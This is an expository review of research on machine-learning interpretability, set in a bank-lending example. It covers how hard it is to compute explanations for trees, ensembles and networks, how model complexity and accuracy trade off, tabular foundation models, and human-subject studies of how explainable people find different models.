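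Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022), in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, proved that some rules make redundant conditions unavoidable in a decision tree. Take a rule that refuses a loan if any one of *m* warning signs is present. Whichever sign the tree tests first, it refuses the loan if that sign is present, and otherwise faces the same problem with one sign fewer. The tree therefore has a path with *m* conditions, *m* − 1 of which record the absence of a warning sign, although the one sign that is present would be a sufficient reason by itself. This happens whatever the order of the tests, even in the smallest possible tree. Rudin's example of a rule with several hundred grounds for refusal has this form, so if the bank stored it as a tree, some paths would be hundreds of conditions long.

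Redundant paths are common in practice. Izza and colleagues trained trees on public datasets with two tools. One was a commercial tool designed to produce interpretable trees, which they limited to a depth of six. On average, 32.1% of its paths were redundant, compared with 46.9% for the other tool. On a lending dataset, 73% of the commercial tool's paths were redundant, and these paths covered 80% of all possible inputs. Izza and colleagues also found at least one redundant path in each of 24 example trees from textbooks and research papers. Optimal sparse trees, which Rudin favours, had redundant paths too. One such tree had a path with five conditions where two were sufficient.

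Deep trees can have paths much longer than an explanation of the prediction needs to be. In a tree for a thyroid dataset, one path had length 40, although five or six inputs were enough to determine the prediction.

Redundant conditions can be removed quickly. The program tries dropping each condition on a path in turn, and puts it back if a leaf with a different decision becomes reachable. For the commercial tool's trees, this took an average of 0.06 seconds per tree, compared with about 70 seconds for training. The result is *irreducible*, meaning that no remaining condition can be dropped, but it may not be the *smallest* sufficient reason, because dropping the conditions in another order might leave fewer. Finding the smallest is still NP-hard (at least as hard as the NP-complete questions), but a bank can probably accept an irreducible reason that is a condition or two longer.

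Izza and colleagues conclude that if interpretability means short explanations, decision trees shouldn't count as interpretable. This seems too strong, since their own algorithm easily shortens a tree's explanations. Their work does weaken the claim that a tree needs no added tools, because the shortened explanation comes from a separate computation after training. That makes it a post-hoc explanation, though one that is exactly faithful to the tree's decisions. The full path is still useful, since an auditor who wants to retrace the tree's computation needs the superfluous steps too.

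### What happens when models vote

In *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025) asked whether ensembles are hard for a computer to explain as well as for a person to read, and whether any difficulty comes from the number, size or kind of component models. They studied the same four questions, plus the computation of Shapley values, a form of feature attribution.

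Combining trees makes all five questions harder. For instance, the minimum change question goes from polynomial time to NP-complete, and counting completions becomes #P-complete. In general, the questions stay hard even with a constant limit on the size of each component. Voting doesn't make the questions harder for neural networks, because one can rewrite an ensemble of networks as a single network.

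Finding the minimum change is NP-complete for an ensemble of as few as two linear models. The proof uses the subset-sum problem, which asks whether some numbers in a given set add up exactly to a target. Suppose one linear model requires at least 50 points and another requires at most 50. If approval needs both votes, the ensemble approves only applicants with exactly 50 points, and finding such an applicant means solving subset-sum. The proof that finding the smallest sufficient reason is Σ₂ᵖ-hard uses five linear models.

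This result matters less for a bank that combines two scorecards with small whole-number points, because subset-sum is hard only when the numbers can be long. When they are small, a table of the reachable totals solves it. Many scorecards are a bigger problem. For example, counting completions stays #P-complete for large ensembles of linear models even if all the weights are small.

Four of the five questions become tractable when the number of trees is fixed at a small value. An algorithm can go through every combination of one leaf from each tree, discard the combinations whose leaves contradict each other, and add up the votes for each of the rest. With *k* trees of *m* leaves each, there are *m*^*k* combinations, which is polynomial in the size of the trees when *k* is fixed. The fifth question, finding the smallest sufficient reason, is NP-hard even for one tree.

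A problem that is tractable in this sense can still be impractical, because the exponent grows with each added tree. Three trees with 50 leaves each give 125,000 combinations of leaves, which is trivial. Ten such trees give about 10^17, and a typical random forest has hundreds of trees. The result helps a bank that would accept a very small ensemble, but offers little to one that already runs a large forest.

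### Explaining one decision or the whole model

*Local vs. Global Interpretability* (Bassan, Amir and Katz, 2024) compares how hard it is to explain one decision with how hard it is to explain the whole model. It defines a global sufficient reason as a set of inputs whose values settle the decision for every possible applicant. This amounts to a list of the inputs that can ever affect the decision.

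For linear models, the global question is harder, as one might expect. Finding the smallest sufficient reason for one decision takes polynomial time, while the global version is coNP-complete because an input can have a weight and still never change a decision. Suppose a scorecard gives 4 points for each of three facts and 1 point for a fourth, and approves at 8. The extra point could matter only to an applicant with exactly 7 points from the other three facts, and nobody can have 7. With many uneven weights, checking whether any combination of the other inputs gives a total where the extra points would matter is again a kind of subset-sum problem.

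For decision trees the order reverses, and finding the smallest sufficient reason is harder for one decision than for the whole model. The problem is NP-complete for one decision but can be solved in polynomial time for the whole model. A single decision can have exponentially many irreducible reasons, and the computer has to find the shortest. Bassan and colleagues proved that a model has only one irreducible global reason, which must therefore be the smallest. The whole-model problem is also easier for neural networks, although both problems remain hard.

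The ranking of model classes on this question depends on who is asking, because the applicant's version is easier to answer for a linear model and the validator's is easier for a tree. Counting completions, however, is as hard locally as it is globally for each of the three classes.

However, the global reason is often a poor explanation. For the loan rule, it contains all four inputs, because even home ownership decides the outcome for an applicant with a past default, a high income and a stable job. In *Unifying Formal Explanations*, Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026) note that such reasons often include nearly every input, so they study reasons that only have to hold with a certain probability.

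If all cases are equally likely, low income is a 75% reason for refusal under the loan rule, since it leads to refusal in six of eight cases. Adding another true fact about the applicant, her clean record, lowers the probability of refusal to 50%. As a result, a computer can't find an irreducible reason of this weaker kind by dropping one fact at a time, because it might be impossible to drop any single fact but possible to drop two together. Finding one is NP-hard even for a decision tree.

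The oddity disappears when predictability is averaged over all applicants, because knowing more inputs then never makes the decision less predictable. Bassan and colleagues use this to find irreducible global reasons for trees in polynomial time. They can do the same for any model, including a large neural network, if the probabilities come from a fixed set of cases such as past applications. This is useful to validators, but the guarantee then covers only those cases and would not reveal strange behaviour towards a kind of applicant missing from the data.

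The choice of cases matters for strict reasons too. A sufficient reason has to hold for every way of filling in the rest of the form, including combinations that never occur. Suppose that nobody without a stable job has a high income. Then "no stable job" is a sufficient reason for refusal among real applicants, because those without one can score at most 5. But limiting explanations to realistic forms requires a way to recognize them, which may take a neural network. *Hard to Explain* (Amir, Bassan and Katz, 2024) proves that the difficulty of explaining the classifier then depends mainly on how hard the same question is for the model that judges realism. Explaining even a simple tree can become NP-hard, so a bank that chooses a tree for its easy explanations may lose that advantage if it wants explanations that consider only plausible applicants.

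### From computing time to human understanding

The results agree with popular opinion about trees and networks, but they don't show that people understand trees better.

The loan rule can be written as a set of three rules: approve if the applicant has a clean record and a high income, or a clean record and a stable job, or a high income, a stable job and a home. Otherwise refuse. This is shorter than the seven-leaf tree, and many people would probably find it easier to read. But Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues (2025) proved in *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* that some explanations are harder to compute for rule sets than for trees. Finding even an irreducible sufficient reason takes polynomial time for a tree but is coNP-hard for a rule set, including when each rule is short. To check that certain facts about an applicant guarantee approval, the computer has to make sure that every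 applicant who shares those facts satisfies at least one rule, and different applicants may satisfy different rules.

They also worked out which limits make the problems manageable. For rule sets, limiting the number of rules is enough, and the computing time is then a polynomial multiplied by a factor that depends only on the limit. Limiting only the length of the rules is not enough. For tree ensembles, limiting both the number of trees and their size is enough, but small trees don't solve the problem if there are many of them. These results are more useful to a bank than the classification alone, because they identify something it can control when it sets up the learning method.

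A model whose explanations take less time to compute can also be harder to read. Based on their 2025 work on ensembles, Bassan and colleagues suggest that a few deep trees are better than many shallow ones. But a weighted sum of one-question trees is a generalized additive model, so a validator can plot the combined effect of each input however many trees there are. Three trees with a thousand leaves each can't be summarized this way. Similarly, a computer can find the minimum change for a million-leaf tree in polynomial time, though nobody would call the tree readable. Complexity theory also doesn't account for Lipton's point that heavily engineered inputs may mean nothing to outsiders.

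The theorems also describe only the worst case in a class. If a problem is NP-complete for neural networks, no method solves it fast for all networks, assuming P ≠ NP, but the bank's own network may still be easy to explain. The loan rule fits into a single network unit, so it belongs to a hard class, but it is also a linear model, and anyone who notices this can use the fast methods. Barceló and colleagues list the focus on worst cases among the limitations of their framework.

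The number of inputs also matters. With four yes/no inputs there are only 16 cases, so a computer can answer all four questions for any model by running it on each case. With 30 inputs there are about a billion cases, which would take about 18 minutes at a million per second. With 60 inputs it would take more than 36,000 years. The differences between model classes become important somewhere in between, and many credit models are probably near or beyond that point.

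Even for large networks, it may be easy to answer the question applicants care about most, which is what few changes would get them the loan. Ordyniak and colleagues point out that one can find small changes for any model that runs quickly by trying them all. With 30 yes/no inputs there are 30 single changes and 435 pairs, so 465 runs of the network will find every way to get the loan by changing one or two answers. Finding the minimum change is hard because of cases where many inputs must change at once, and advice to change twelve things is of little use to an applicant anyway. Real forms include amounts, such as income and debt, so a search must also consider how much to change them.

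Sufficient reasons don't have this shortcut. To confirm that two facts guarantee a refusal, the computer may have to rule out an approval in all 2^28 (about 268 million) remaining cases. For a network, checking "you would have got the loan with a stable job" takes one run, while checking "we refuse everyone in your position" may take an enormous number.

The theory is also incomplete. *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (2026) reviews results on how hard it is to compute which changes to an input would or wouldn't have changed a decision. It reports that the difficulty varies greatly with the model and the type of explanation, and is still unknown in many cases.

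The proofs guarantee, before a bank has any data, that if it uses a single decision tree, it will be able to check any claimed reason for a refusal exactly and in polynomial time. They give no such guarantee for a neural network, though the bank may still be able to do this for the particular network it trains. But both the time a check takes and a person's chance of being able to read the tree depend on the tree's size. It takes measurement to find out how large trees get on real data and how much accuracy a bank loses by keeping them small.

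## Measurements of trained models: size, number of steps and accuracy

A bank can measure a trained model's size by counting its parts. In a linear model, these are the weights that aren't zero, because an input with a weight of zero has no effect on the score. In a tree, they are the nodes, which include both questions and leaves. Billa and colleagues used both counts and treated any weight smaller than 10⁻⁶ as zero.

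Such counts work well when two models have the same form. Lasso fits linear models with a penalty on large weights, which pushes many of them to zero. Billa and colleagues found that it produced shorter formulas than ordinary linear regression, with no significant loss of accuracy. When they added powers and products of the inputs, such as income squared or income times age, lasso's accuracy rose, but the formulas became much longer.

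Comparing models of different forms is harder. A linear model can't have more weights than inputs, while a tree can keep growing as long as there are cases left to split. Jo, Aghaei and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Fair Decision Trees*, therefore proposed a measure for every model class. They call it *decision complexity* and define it as the smallest number of parameters that a trained classifier needs to make a prediction for a new case. They also give a counting rule for each class. Applied to loan models with four inputs, the rules give these results:

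| Model | What the rule counts | Decision complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model | weights and the constant | 4 + 1 = 5 |
| Tree with 6 questions and 7 leaves | nodes | 6 + 7 = 13 |
| Network with two hidden layers of 16 units and one output | connections | 4 × 16 + 16 × 16 + 16 × 1 = 336 |
| Forest of 100 such trees | nodes in all the trees | 100 × 13 = 1,300 |
| Nearest neighbours with 10,000 past loans | past cases | 10,000 |

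The last number is so high because a person applying the nearest-neighbour method by hand would have to compare the new applicant with every past borrower. Billa and colleagues still class the method as interpretable, because one can trace each prediction to a few similar cases.

### Is the forest harder to understand than the network?

By this count, the forest is almost four times as complex as the network. The two are about equal if one counts only what a single prediction uses, which seems closer to the definition. No applicant passes through all thirteen nodes of the loan tree. If the sixteen kinds of applicant are equally common, an applicant faces 2.6 questions on average before reaching a leaf, so a prediction uses about 3.6 nodes. A forest of 100 such trees then uses about 360 nodes per prediction, while the network uses all 336 of its connections.

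Most people would probably still understand the forest better than the network, because the forest's questions are about familiar things such as income, while the network's inner weights are not. The count doesn't measure this difference in decomposability.

The count also depends on how the model is stored. A forest of a hundred identical copies of the loan tree has 1,300 nodes but makes the same decisions as one copy. The single network unit that computes the loan rule has a decision complexity of 4, but the same weights have a complexity of 5 as a linear model, because the constant is counted only for linear models. With four yes/no inputs, the bank could replace either the forest or the network with a table of sixteen rows.

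A model that contains many numbers can also be readable. Suppose a bank stores the four curves of an additive model as 250 points each. The model then contains 1,000 numbers, about three times as many as the network has connections, but a validator can view it as four graphs.

Jo and colleagues say that their step count captures part of simulatability, and it is reasonable for that purpose. Someone can work through 5 or 13 steps by hand, but hardly anyone will work through 336 or 1,300, so the count can show that a model is too big to simulate by hand. It is a poor way to rank the models that are too big, which are the ones people usually argue about.

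One way to avoid the storage problem is to measure what the model does. Schneider, Bischl and Thomas use three such measures: how many inputs the model uses, how many of them interact, and how many have an effect that changes direction, as when a score rises with age and then falls. The loan rule gets the same result on all three whether the bank stores it as points, a tree or a forest. These measures would help a validator who wants to know how the model behaves, but they don't measure whether she could follow the calculation.

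### What an interpretable method costs in accuracy

Jo and colleagues wanted a measure of complexity so that they could calculate how much accuracy is lost by requiring an interpretable model. Their method searches for the most accurate tree up to a given depth. On new cases, its trees were on average 4.2 percentage points less accurate than the best complex models. For a bank with 10,000 applicants, that would mean about 420 more wrong decisions. But they compared the models under a fairness constraint, a fixed limit on how differently each could treat protected groups, so the figure applies to shallow trees under that constraint. Other interpretable models may lose less accuracy.

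Billa and colleagues measured how much the choice of interpretable method matters. They tested nine methods for regression, which means predicting an amount (such as how much money a bank will recover from a defaulted loan), and seven for classification into two groups. Four methods do both, so they tested twelve methods in all. They used 216 datasets from a public collection, 137 for regression and 79 for classification. For each method and dataset, they tried up to 50 settings and tested the best one on held-out data.

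In regression, the ranking was fairly stable. Explainable Boosting Machines, a kind of additive model, ranked first. Symbolic regression (which searches for a short formula), an additive model that learns its curves with a neural network, and lasso with powers and products followed. Single trees, nearest neighbours and plain linear models came last. When Billa and colleagues held back a quarter of the range of outcomes and tested the models on it, the three leading methods still ranked highest, while single trees did relatively worse.

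In classification, Explainable Boosting Machines had a slight advantage and naive Bayes, a simple probability model, did badly. The other methods overlapped too much to rank. Billa and colleagues also tried to predict how hard a dataset would be from properties such as its size and how linear its patterns were. These properties explained 64% of the variation in regression but only 28% in classification, and they could rarely be used to predict which of two classifiers would do better. Deciding whether to refuse a loan is a classification problem, so a bank can't rely on a general ranking, even among interpretable methods, and has to train several and compare them.

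Billa and colleagues' results for symbolic regression also suggest that forcing formulas to be simple can limit performance. Symbolic regression did very well on small datasets but fell behind on large ones. Its formulas stayed short however many cases there were, and more training time didn't help. They think the penalty on length kept the method from using the finer patterns that more data reveal.

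Billa and colleagues compared interpretable methods only with each other, so their results don't show what a bank gives up by avoiding black boxes. In *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024) tested seven kinds of generalized additive model against seven commonly used machine-learning models on twenty tabular datasets. With cross-validation and an extensive search for good settings, this took 68,500 model runs. They concluded that there is "no strict trade-off" between performance and interpretability on tabular data.

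This is a fairly weak claim. A strict trade-off would mean that the more interpretable model is always less accurate, and a few accurate additive models are enough to refute that. Black boxes could still be slightly more accurate on average. Kruschel and colleagues also assessed the interpretability of different model classes, partly by examining the models' graphs, and decision trees scored low. Billa and colleagues call this result counter-intuitive, which illustrates how little agreement there is about interpretability.

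*Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications* (Doohan, Kook and Burke, 2025) reviews 143 papers that compared these two classes on 430 datasets in total. Neither class was consistently better. Networks tended to do better with more data and more inputs, though this advantage shrank over time. When a paper tried several versions of a model, the reviewers recorded the best one, so both classes may look somewhat better than they would in ordinary use.

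Networks probably gain from having more inputs because inputs can interact. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that additive models lose accuracy on data where interactions among many inputs dominate. A small example shows why. Suppose the right rule is to approve a loan when exactly one of two facts is true, and an additive model approves at a score of *t* or more. Writing 1 for yes and 0 for no, it would need:

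- *f*₁(1) + *f*₂(0) ≥ *t* and *f*₁(0) + *f*₂(1) ≥ *t*, to approve both applicants with one fact;
- *f*₁(0) + *f*₂(0) < *t* and *f*₁(1) + *f*₂(1) < *t*, to refuse the other two.

The first line sums to at least 2*t* and the second to less than 2*t*. Both sums contain the same four terms, so no choice of curves can work. Adding a term for the pair of inputs solves the problem, and Explainable Boosting Machines can include such terms. With only single-input and pairwise terms, these models would still fail on a rule that depends in the same way on three inputs. Interactions in credit data are rarely this sharp, which may be why additive models do so well there.

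In some applications, choosing an explainable model sacrifices almost no accuracy. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues, 2026) compares ten kinds of model trained to detect past heart attacks in a survey of 442,067 Americans. It measures accuracy by AUROC, the probability that a model gives a higher score to a random person who has had a heart attack than to a random person who hasn't. The best model reached 0.844, the Explainable Boosting Machine reached 0.843, and even logistic regression reached 0.841.

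The choice of inputs affected the scores far more than the choice of model. Earlier studies of these surveys reported scores of about 0.89, but they included two inputs that often result from heart disease: a diagnosis of angina or coronary disease, and a chest scan. Removing these lowered every model's score by about 0.05, roughly eleven times the difference between the best and the worst model.

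### Tabular foundation models

The best model in that study, by a margin of only 0.0001, was a *tabular foundation model*, a new kind of neural network that its developers train once, usually on artificial tables. A bank can use one without training anything. It gives the network records of past borrowers, including their outcomes, along with records of new applicants, and the network predicts the applicants' outcomes. TabPFN was the first such model, and there are now many.

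*NVIDIA Kumo Tabular* (Qu, Hudovernik and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the strongest of these models. The largest version has about 214 million parameters and was trained on well over a hundred million artificial tables. It averages sixteen runs for each prediction, and every run uses the bank's table of past loans. The network and the table together therefore act as the trained model, so you can't tell from a description of the network alone how the bank will treat an applicant.

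Boosted trees were the most accurate methods for two decades, but Qu and colleagues report that the strongest foundation models now rank well ahead of even carefully tuned boosted trees on two broad benchmarks. Their own largest model ranks first on both.

A ranking doesn't show how large the advantage is. Both benchmarks use Elo ratings, a system best known from chess. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) explains that a lead of 400 points means an expected win rate of 91%, or ten wins for every loss. But a model that beats its rivals only slightly on nearly every dataset also gets a high rating. *TabTune* (2025), which introduces a software library for these models, puts their gain over boosted trees at typically 2 to 4 percentage points of accuracy. This is about the same size as the loss of accuracy that Jo and colleagues measured for shallow trees.

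The advantage also varies with the data. *Beyond IID* (June 2026) compared eleven models on 142 datasets. Foundation models were clearly better than the others on half the datasets and matched the best of them on another 20%. They did worse on tables with more than 100,000 rows and on tasks that involve an unfamiliar group, such as patients from a new hospital. By November, the largest Kumo model led this benchmark overall, so some of these weaknesses may already be gone.

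Older studies of additive models therefore probably underestimate how much accuracy a bank now gives up by using one, at least on small and medium-sized tables. If a good additive model roughly equals boosted trees, and foundation models beat boosted trees by a few points, the gap has grown by about that much. This estimate is indirect, and when Bin Tareaf and colleagues compared additive models with foundation models directly, they found almost no difference. But they used foundation models from 2025, and their data may not have left much room for improvement.

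Foundation models are also harder to interpret than the models they replace. *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass* (2026) describes itself as the first analysis of what happens inside TabPFN. It finds some recognizable structure in the network's intermediate results, but says researchers still understand very little about how these models compute their predictions. For now, a bank that wants the extra accuracy has to rely on post-hoc explanations.

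Erickson and colleagues found that most methods are most accurate when one trains several versions with different settings and combines them. Combined trees are much harder to read than a single tree. But averaging the scores of several additive models produces another additive model, in which the curves for income, for example, are averaged into one curve, so the validator has no more graphs to read than before.

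### Images and text

The discussion so far concerns tables, in which each column has a fixed meaning. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, none of which has a fixed meaning. A linear model could assign a weight to each number, but if the photographer moved slightly to the left, a chair in the photograph would fall on different pixels and different weights would apply to it. A short list of non-zero weights wouldn't help much either, because people learn nothing from a weight on the redness of one pixel.

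Counting how often each word occurs gives text something like the columns of a table. A linear model on these counts is easy to read and often good enough for sorting documents by topic. But it gives the same score to "the bank sued the customer" and "the customer sued the bank". To tell them apart, a model must consider word order, and the number of possible combinations is enormous.

Readable models such as small trees and additive models therefore lose much more accuracy on images and text than on tables. Even Rudin, who doubts the trade-off for tables, accepts that deep networks are the most accurate models for images and text, but she argues that these networks can be interpretable. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a survey she wrote with colleagues, maintains that interpretable models can solve even the most difficult benchmarks in computer vision. These models are still deep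 networks, but their designers constrain part of the calculation so that people can recognize it, for example by having the network compare parts of a new picture of a bird with parts of its training pictures. A person can check the comparison, though the layers that determine similarity remain as hard to read as those in any other deep network. This is a much weaker kind of interpretability than that of a scorecard, and counting nodes or weights wouldn't measure it.

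### When a simple and accurate model should exist

The near-tie in the heart-attack study is an example of what Breiman called the Rashomon effect, in which many different models are about equally accurate. One can make the idea precise by choosing a margin ε. If *L*(*f*) is the error of model *f*, and *f*\* is the best model in a class, the *Rashomon set* contains every model in the class with

*L*(*f*) ≤ *L*(*f*\*) + ε.

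Semenova, Rudin and Parr used these sets, as Jo and colleagues report, to judge how likely it is that a class contains a simpler model of similar accuracy. A short calculation gives the core of the argument. Suppose that a fraction *p* of all the models in a large class belong to the Rashomon set, and that *k* of the models in the class are simple. If the simple models are spread through the class like a random sample, the probability that at least one of them is in the set is about

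1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

If each of 5,000 simple models independently has a probability *p* = 1/1,000 of being in the Rashomon set, the chance that at least one is in it is more than 99%. If *p* = 1/1,000,000, the chance is only 0.5%. So a simple, accurate model is likely to exist when the Rashomon set is large. Rudin expects large Rashomon sets for noisy outcomes such as loan defaults.

The weak point is the assumption about the random sample. Simple models resemble each other, so they can all be inaccurate on the same problem. Suppose the right rule were to approve an applicant when the number of "yes" answers on a twenty-question form is even, and all combinations of answers were equally common. A path through a decision tree that skipped even one question could do no better than a coin toss, so an accurate tree would need 2^20 leaves, or about a million. Having many small trees to choose from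 would not help, because none would come close. The rule itself fits in one sentence, so whether a simple model exists also depends on which models count as simple.

A bank can't usually measure the Rashomon set, because the class contains far too many models. It can check instead whether very different methods reach almost the same accuracy, as the ten models in the heart-attack study did. If they do, there is more reason to expect that a simple model can match the best one. There is less reason to expect this where a foundation model beats everything else by several points. Neither result is conclusive, because all the methods may have missed the same pattern in the first case, and the search for a simple model may not have been thorough enough in the second.

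The margin also has to be chosen for each application, because it can't be derived mathematically. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites the statistician David Hand's finding that simple models often achieve more than 90% of the predictive power of complex ones. That might be enough for sorting customer emails. A lender with millions of loans could lose a lot of money over half a percentage point, so it would need a narrower margin, which makes the Rashomon set much smaller.

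Equally accurate models can also give the same person different scores. In the heart-attack study, the scores of the Explainable Boosting Machine correlated at about 0.99 with those of the tree ensembles but at only 0.83 with those of the foundation models. Part of this difference may come from training, since Bin Tareaf and colleagues gave extra weight to the rare heart-attack cases when training the other models but not the foundation models. Even so, two lenders with equally accurate models could reach different decisions about the same applicant.

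If a simple and accurate model exists, a black box can help the bank find it. Recent versions of the algorithm for optimal sparse trees use an ensemble's predictions to guide the search, which Billa and colleagues say makes it much faster. The bank can then test the small tree and the ensemble on the same held-out loans to measure how much accuracy it would give up by using the interpretable tree. A general comparison of methods can't provide that figure for a particular tree and dataset.

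## Experiments in which people use or rate different kinds of model

A bank that chooses a readable decision tree over a more accurate black box expects people to benefit. Researchers measure this benefit in three main ways. They ask people to rate how explainable a model is, test whether people can predict its outputs, or have people make decisions with it and check whether the decisions improve.

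The results can differ for the same person. A loan officer might like a tree diagram that she can't follow. Or she might follow it perfectly and still approve a loan because she didn't notice that the tree had made a mistake.

### How explainable people say the models are

In 2022, Herm and colleagues asked medical students to imagine being a physician who couldn't hand the case to anyone else. The students saw predictions from five kinds of model, each with whatever explanation the model provides by itself, and rated the explanations from 1 to 7. One group of 100 rated models that detect heart disease from 13 facts about a patient, and another of 101 rated models that detect tumours in brain scans. The table gives the median ratings and each model's accuracy.

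| Model | Heart: rating | Heart: accuracy | Scans: rating | Scans: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 6 | 74% | 4 | 58% |
| Random forest | 5 | 78% | 4 | 66% |
| Linear regression | 4 | 63% | 3 | 44% |
| Support vector machine | 3.5 | 82% | 3 | 66% |
| Deep neural network | 2 | 84% | 2 | 89% |

The published charts put linear regression at or near the explainable end and ensembles next to neural networks, but the students preferred the forest to linear regression in both studies. Their ratings fell into three groups, with the tree and the forest at the top, linear regression and the support vector machine in the middle, and the neural network at the bottom.

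The forest probably did so well because the students saw a display much like that of a single tree. The forest contained 100 trees, and Herm and colleagues didn't show all of them. They admit that this may have inflated the rating. The network's low rating was almost inevitable, because the network came with no explanation.

The ratings for the brain scans are harder to trust. Herm and colleagues had expected no difference between the models there, because a tree that tests single pixels explains very little, but the students still rated the trees higher. The tree was barely more accurate than always answering "no tumour", which would be right for about 55% of the scans, and linear regression was less accurate than that. The students didn't know how accurate the models were, and they rated the explanations of both these models higher than those of a network that was right 89% of the time.

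A second experiment kept the model fixed and varied the explanation. The 98 participants all rated the same brain-scan network, with these median results:

| What the participants saw | Rating |
|---|---|
| No explanation | 2 |
| The areas the network relies on in general | 3 |
| How changes to the scan would alter the output | 4 |
| The areas that didn't matter for this prediction | 5 |
| The areas that mattered for this prediction | 6 |
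| Similar scans with their predictions | 6 |

Changing the explanation raised the network's rating from 2 to 6, a difference as large as the one between the network and the tree in the heart study. Participants preferred explanations of the single case to those of the model in general. That preference suits a doctor with one patient, but a validator might well have ranked them the other way round. The ratings also don't depend on whether the explanations were right, because Herm and colleagues only wanted to know which type people prefer.

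They didn't measure understanding either. They assumed that it goes along with ratings and task performance, and cited their own earlier work. An earlier version of the study, which Wanner, Herm and colleagues published in 2021, used four datasets and included both high-stakes and low-stakes uses. It reached a similar result, and found that the trade-off between accuracy and perceived explainability varied with the situation.

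### Feeling that one understands a model

*It's Just Not That Simple* (Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues, 2022) collected ratings and test results from the same people, which makes it possible to check whether ratings match understanding. The study covered two public-policy tasks and recruited 168 people who work in education and 168 who work in real estate. The education models predicted which Portuguese students would fail their final year, so that a school could offer them tutoring. The housing models predicted which houses in one American county would sell for at least $645,000, so that tax assessors could decide which ones to inspect.

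Each participant saw one interpretable model and one black box. The interpretable model was either a decision tree with its diagram or a linear regression with its formula. The black box was a random forest, with or without feature attributions for the case being predicted (calculated with SHAP, a technique based on Shapley values). For every model, participants also saw how important each input was overall. They had to predict the model's output for one case and name its most important input.

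Bell and colleagues found no significant difference between interpretable models and black boxes on either test. Neither rating favoured the interpretable models, and participants in both groups found them significantly more confusing than the forests. In their discussion, Bell and colleagues say that none of the four measures (two tests and two ratings) showed a difference, but their statistics show one for confusion.

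The study is too weak to show that a forest is as explainable as a tree. Each participant answered only one question of each type per model, so the study could have missed a moderate difference. Common sense also helps with these questions. A student with terrible first-year grades will probably fail, and anyone can guess, without knowing how the forest works, that a sensible model predicts this. Bell and colleagues accept this, and compare the forest to a television, which people can operate without knowing how it produces a picture. The comparison works for a loan officer with routine applications, but less well for a validator, who is looking for cases where the model's predictions go against common sense.

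In the education group, participants' perceived understanding also differed from their tested understanding. They felt they understood the tree significantly better than the linear regression or the forest with attributions, but only 78% of those who saw the tree could name its most important input, the first-year grade, compared with 94% for the linear regression and 96% for the forest with attributions. Bell and colleagues think people picked an input from the top or bottom of the tree diagram, even though the instructions had told them how important each input was. Some participants also misread the question and looked for the input that mattered most for the one student they were shown, so the test may understate what they knew.

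About a third of the time, participants reported being confused. In the education group, the confused participants were much worse at predicting outputs, except when they saw the forest without attributions, which had the least to read. Bell and colleagues take this as a sign of information overload. That may be right, but the experiment didn't control who was confused. Participants who struggle with diagrams and formulas would also report more confusion and make more mistakes, and they would do relatively well with a display that contained neither.

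### Working through a model by hand

Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, trained models on artificial data with inputs called *a*, *b*, *c* and so on, so that participants couldn't rely on common sense. They recruited 1,000 people online and analysed the answers of the 930 who passed an attention check and said they had really tried. Each person worked with a decision tree, a logistic regression and a very small neural network, each with two to five inputs.

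Participants saw the tree as an ordinary diagram. For the logistic regression, they filled in a worksheet, multiplying each input by its weight and adding up the results. For the network, they filled in the same kind of worksheet once for each unit. After working out the yes-or-no output, they saw a slightly changed input and had to give the new output without a fresh worksheet.

| Model | Right output | Right output after the change | Both right |
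|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Small neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

Guessing would give 50% in each of the first two columns. These results support the popular view that people find trees and linear models easier than networks, but the sizes of the gaps are surprising. On the first task, logistic regression was much closer to the network than to the tree, and its lead over the network wasn't statistically significant. Only the second task clearly separated logistic regression from the network, and on that task people did no better with the network than by guessing.

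Part of the tree's advantage over logistic regression may come from the worksheet. After finding the total *t*, participants had to calculate

1 / (1 + 2.7^(−*t*))

and answer "yes" if the result was at least 0.5. This step is unnecessary. The result is at least 0.5 exactly when 2.7^(−*t*) is at most 1, which is when *t* is zero or more. The worksheet could have told people to answer "yes" unless the total was negative. A bank's scorecard with whole-number points would be easier still, so the 64% probably underestimates how well people can use a linear model.

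Slack and colleagues also wanted a measure that predicts difficulty for any kind of model, so they counted the operations a computer performs when it runs the model on one case. For a tree, they counted three operations for each question on the path and two at the end, so a path with five questions takes 17 operations and one with ten takes 32. This measure resembles the decision complexity of Jo and colleagues, but it counts the steps for a particular case.

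People took longer as the number of operations rose, and some needed more than half an hour for a network. Accuracy fell clearly with the number of operations only for trees. Slack and colleagues suggest that people may struggle with any model that takes more than about 100 operations. However, only the networks took that many, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the number of operations from the effect of the kind of model. By their count, a path through a tree would need 33 questions to reach 100 operations. The experiment therefore doesn't test Lipton's claim that a compact network can be easier to follow than a deep tree, though the results for trees support his view that size matters.

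### Rules, tables and new concepts

Two models of the same length can also differ in how hard they are to read. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) studied this in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, using sets of if-then rules they wrote by hand to resemble a learning method's output. The rules described which foods or medicines suited various aliens, so participants couldn't rely on prior knowledge. Participants had to work out a recommendation, check one, or decide whether a recommendation would still be right if one fact about the alien changed.

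The experiments varied the number and length of the rules, how often conditions recurred, and how many new concepts the rules introduced. For example, a bank's lending rules might define a "settled applicant" as someone with a stable job and a home, and then use that phrase in other rules. Lage and colleagues found that new concepts affected people's performance more than repeated conditions did, in all the tasks and for both foods and medicines.

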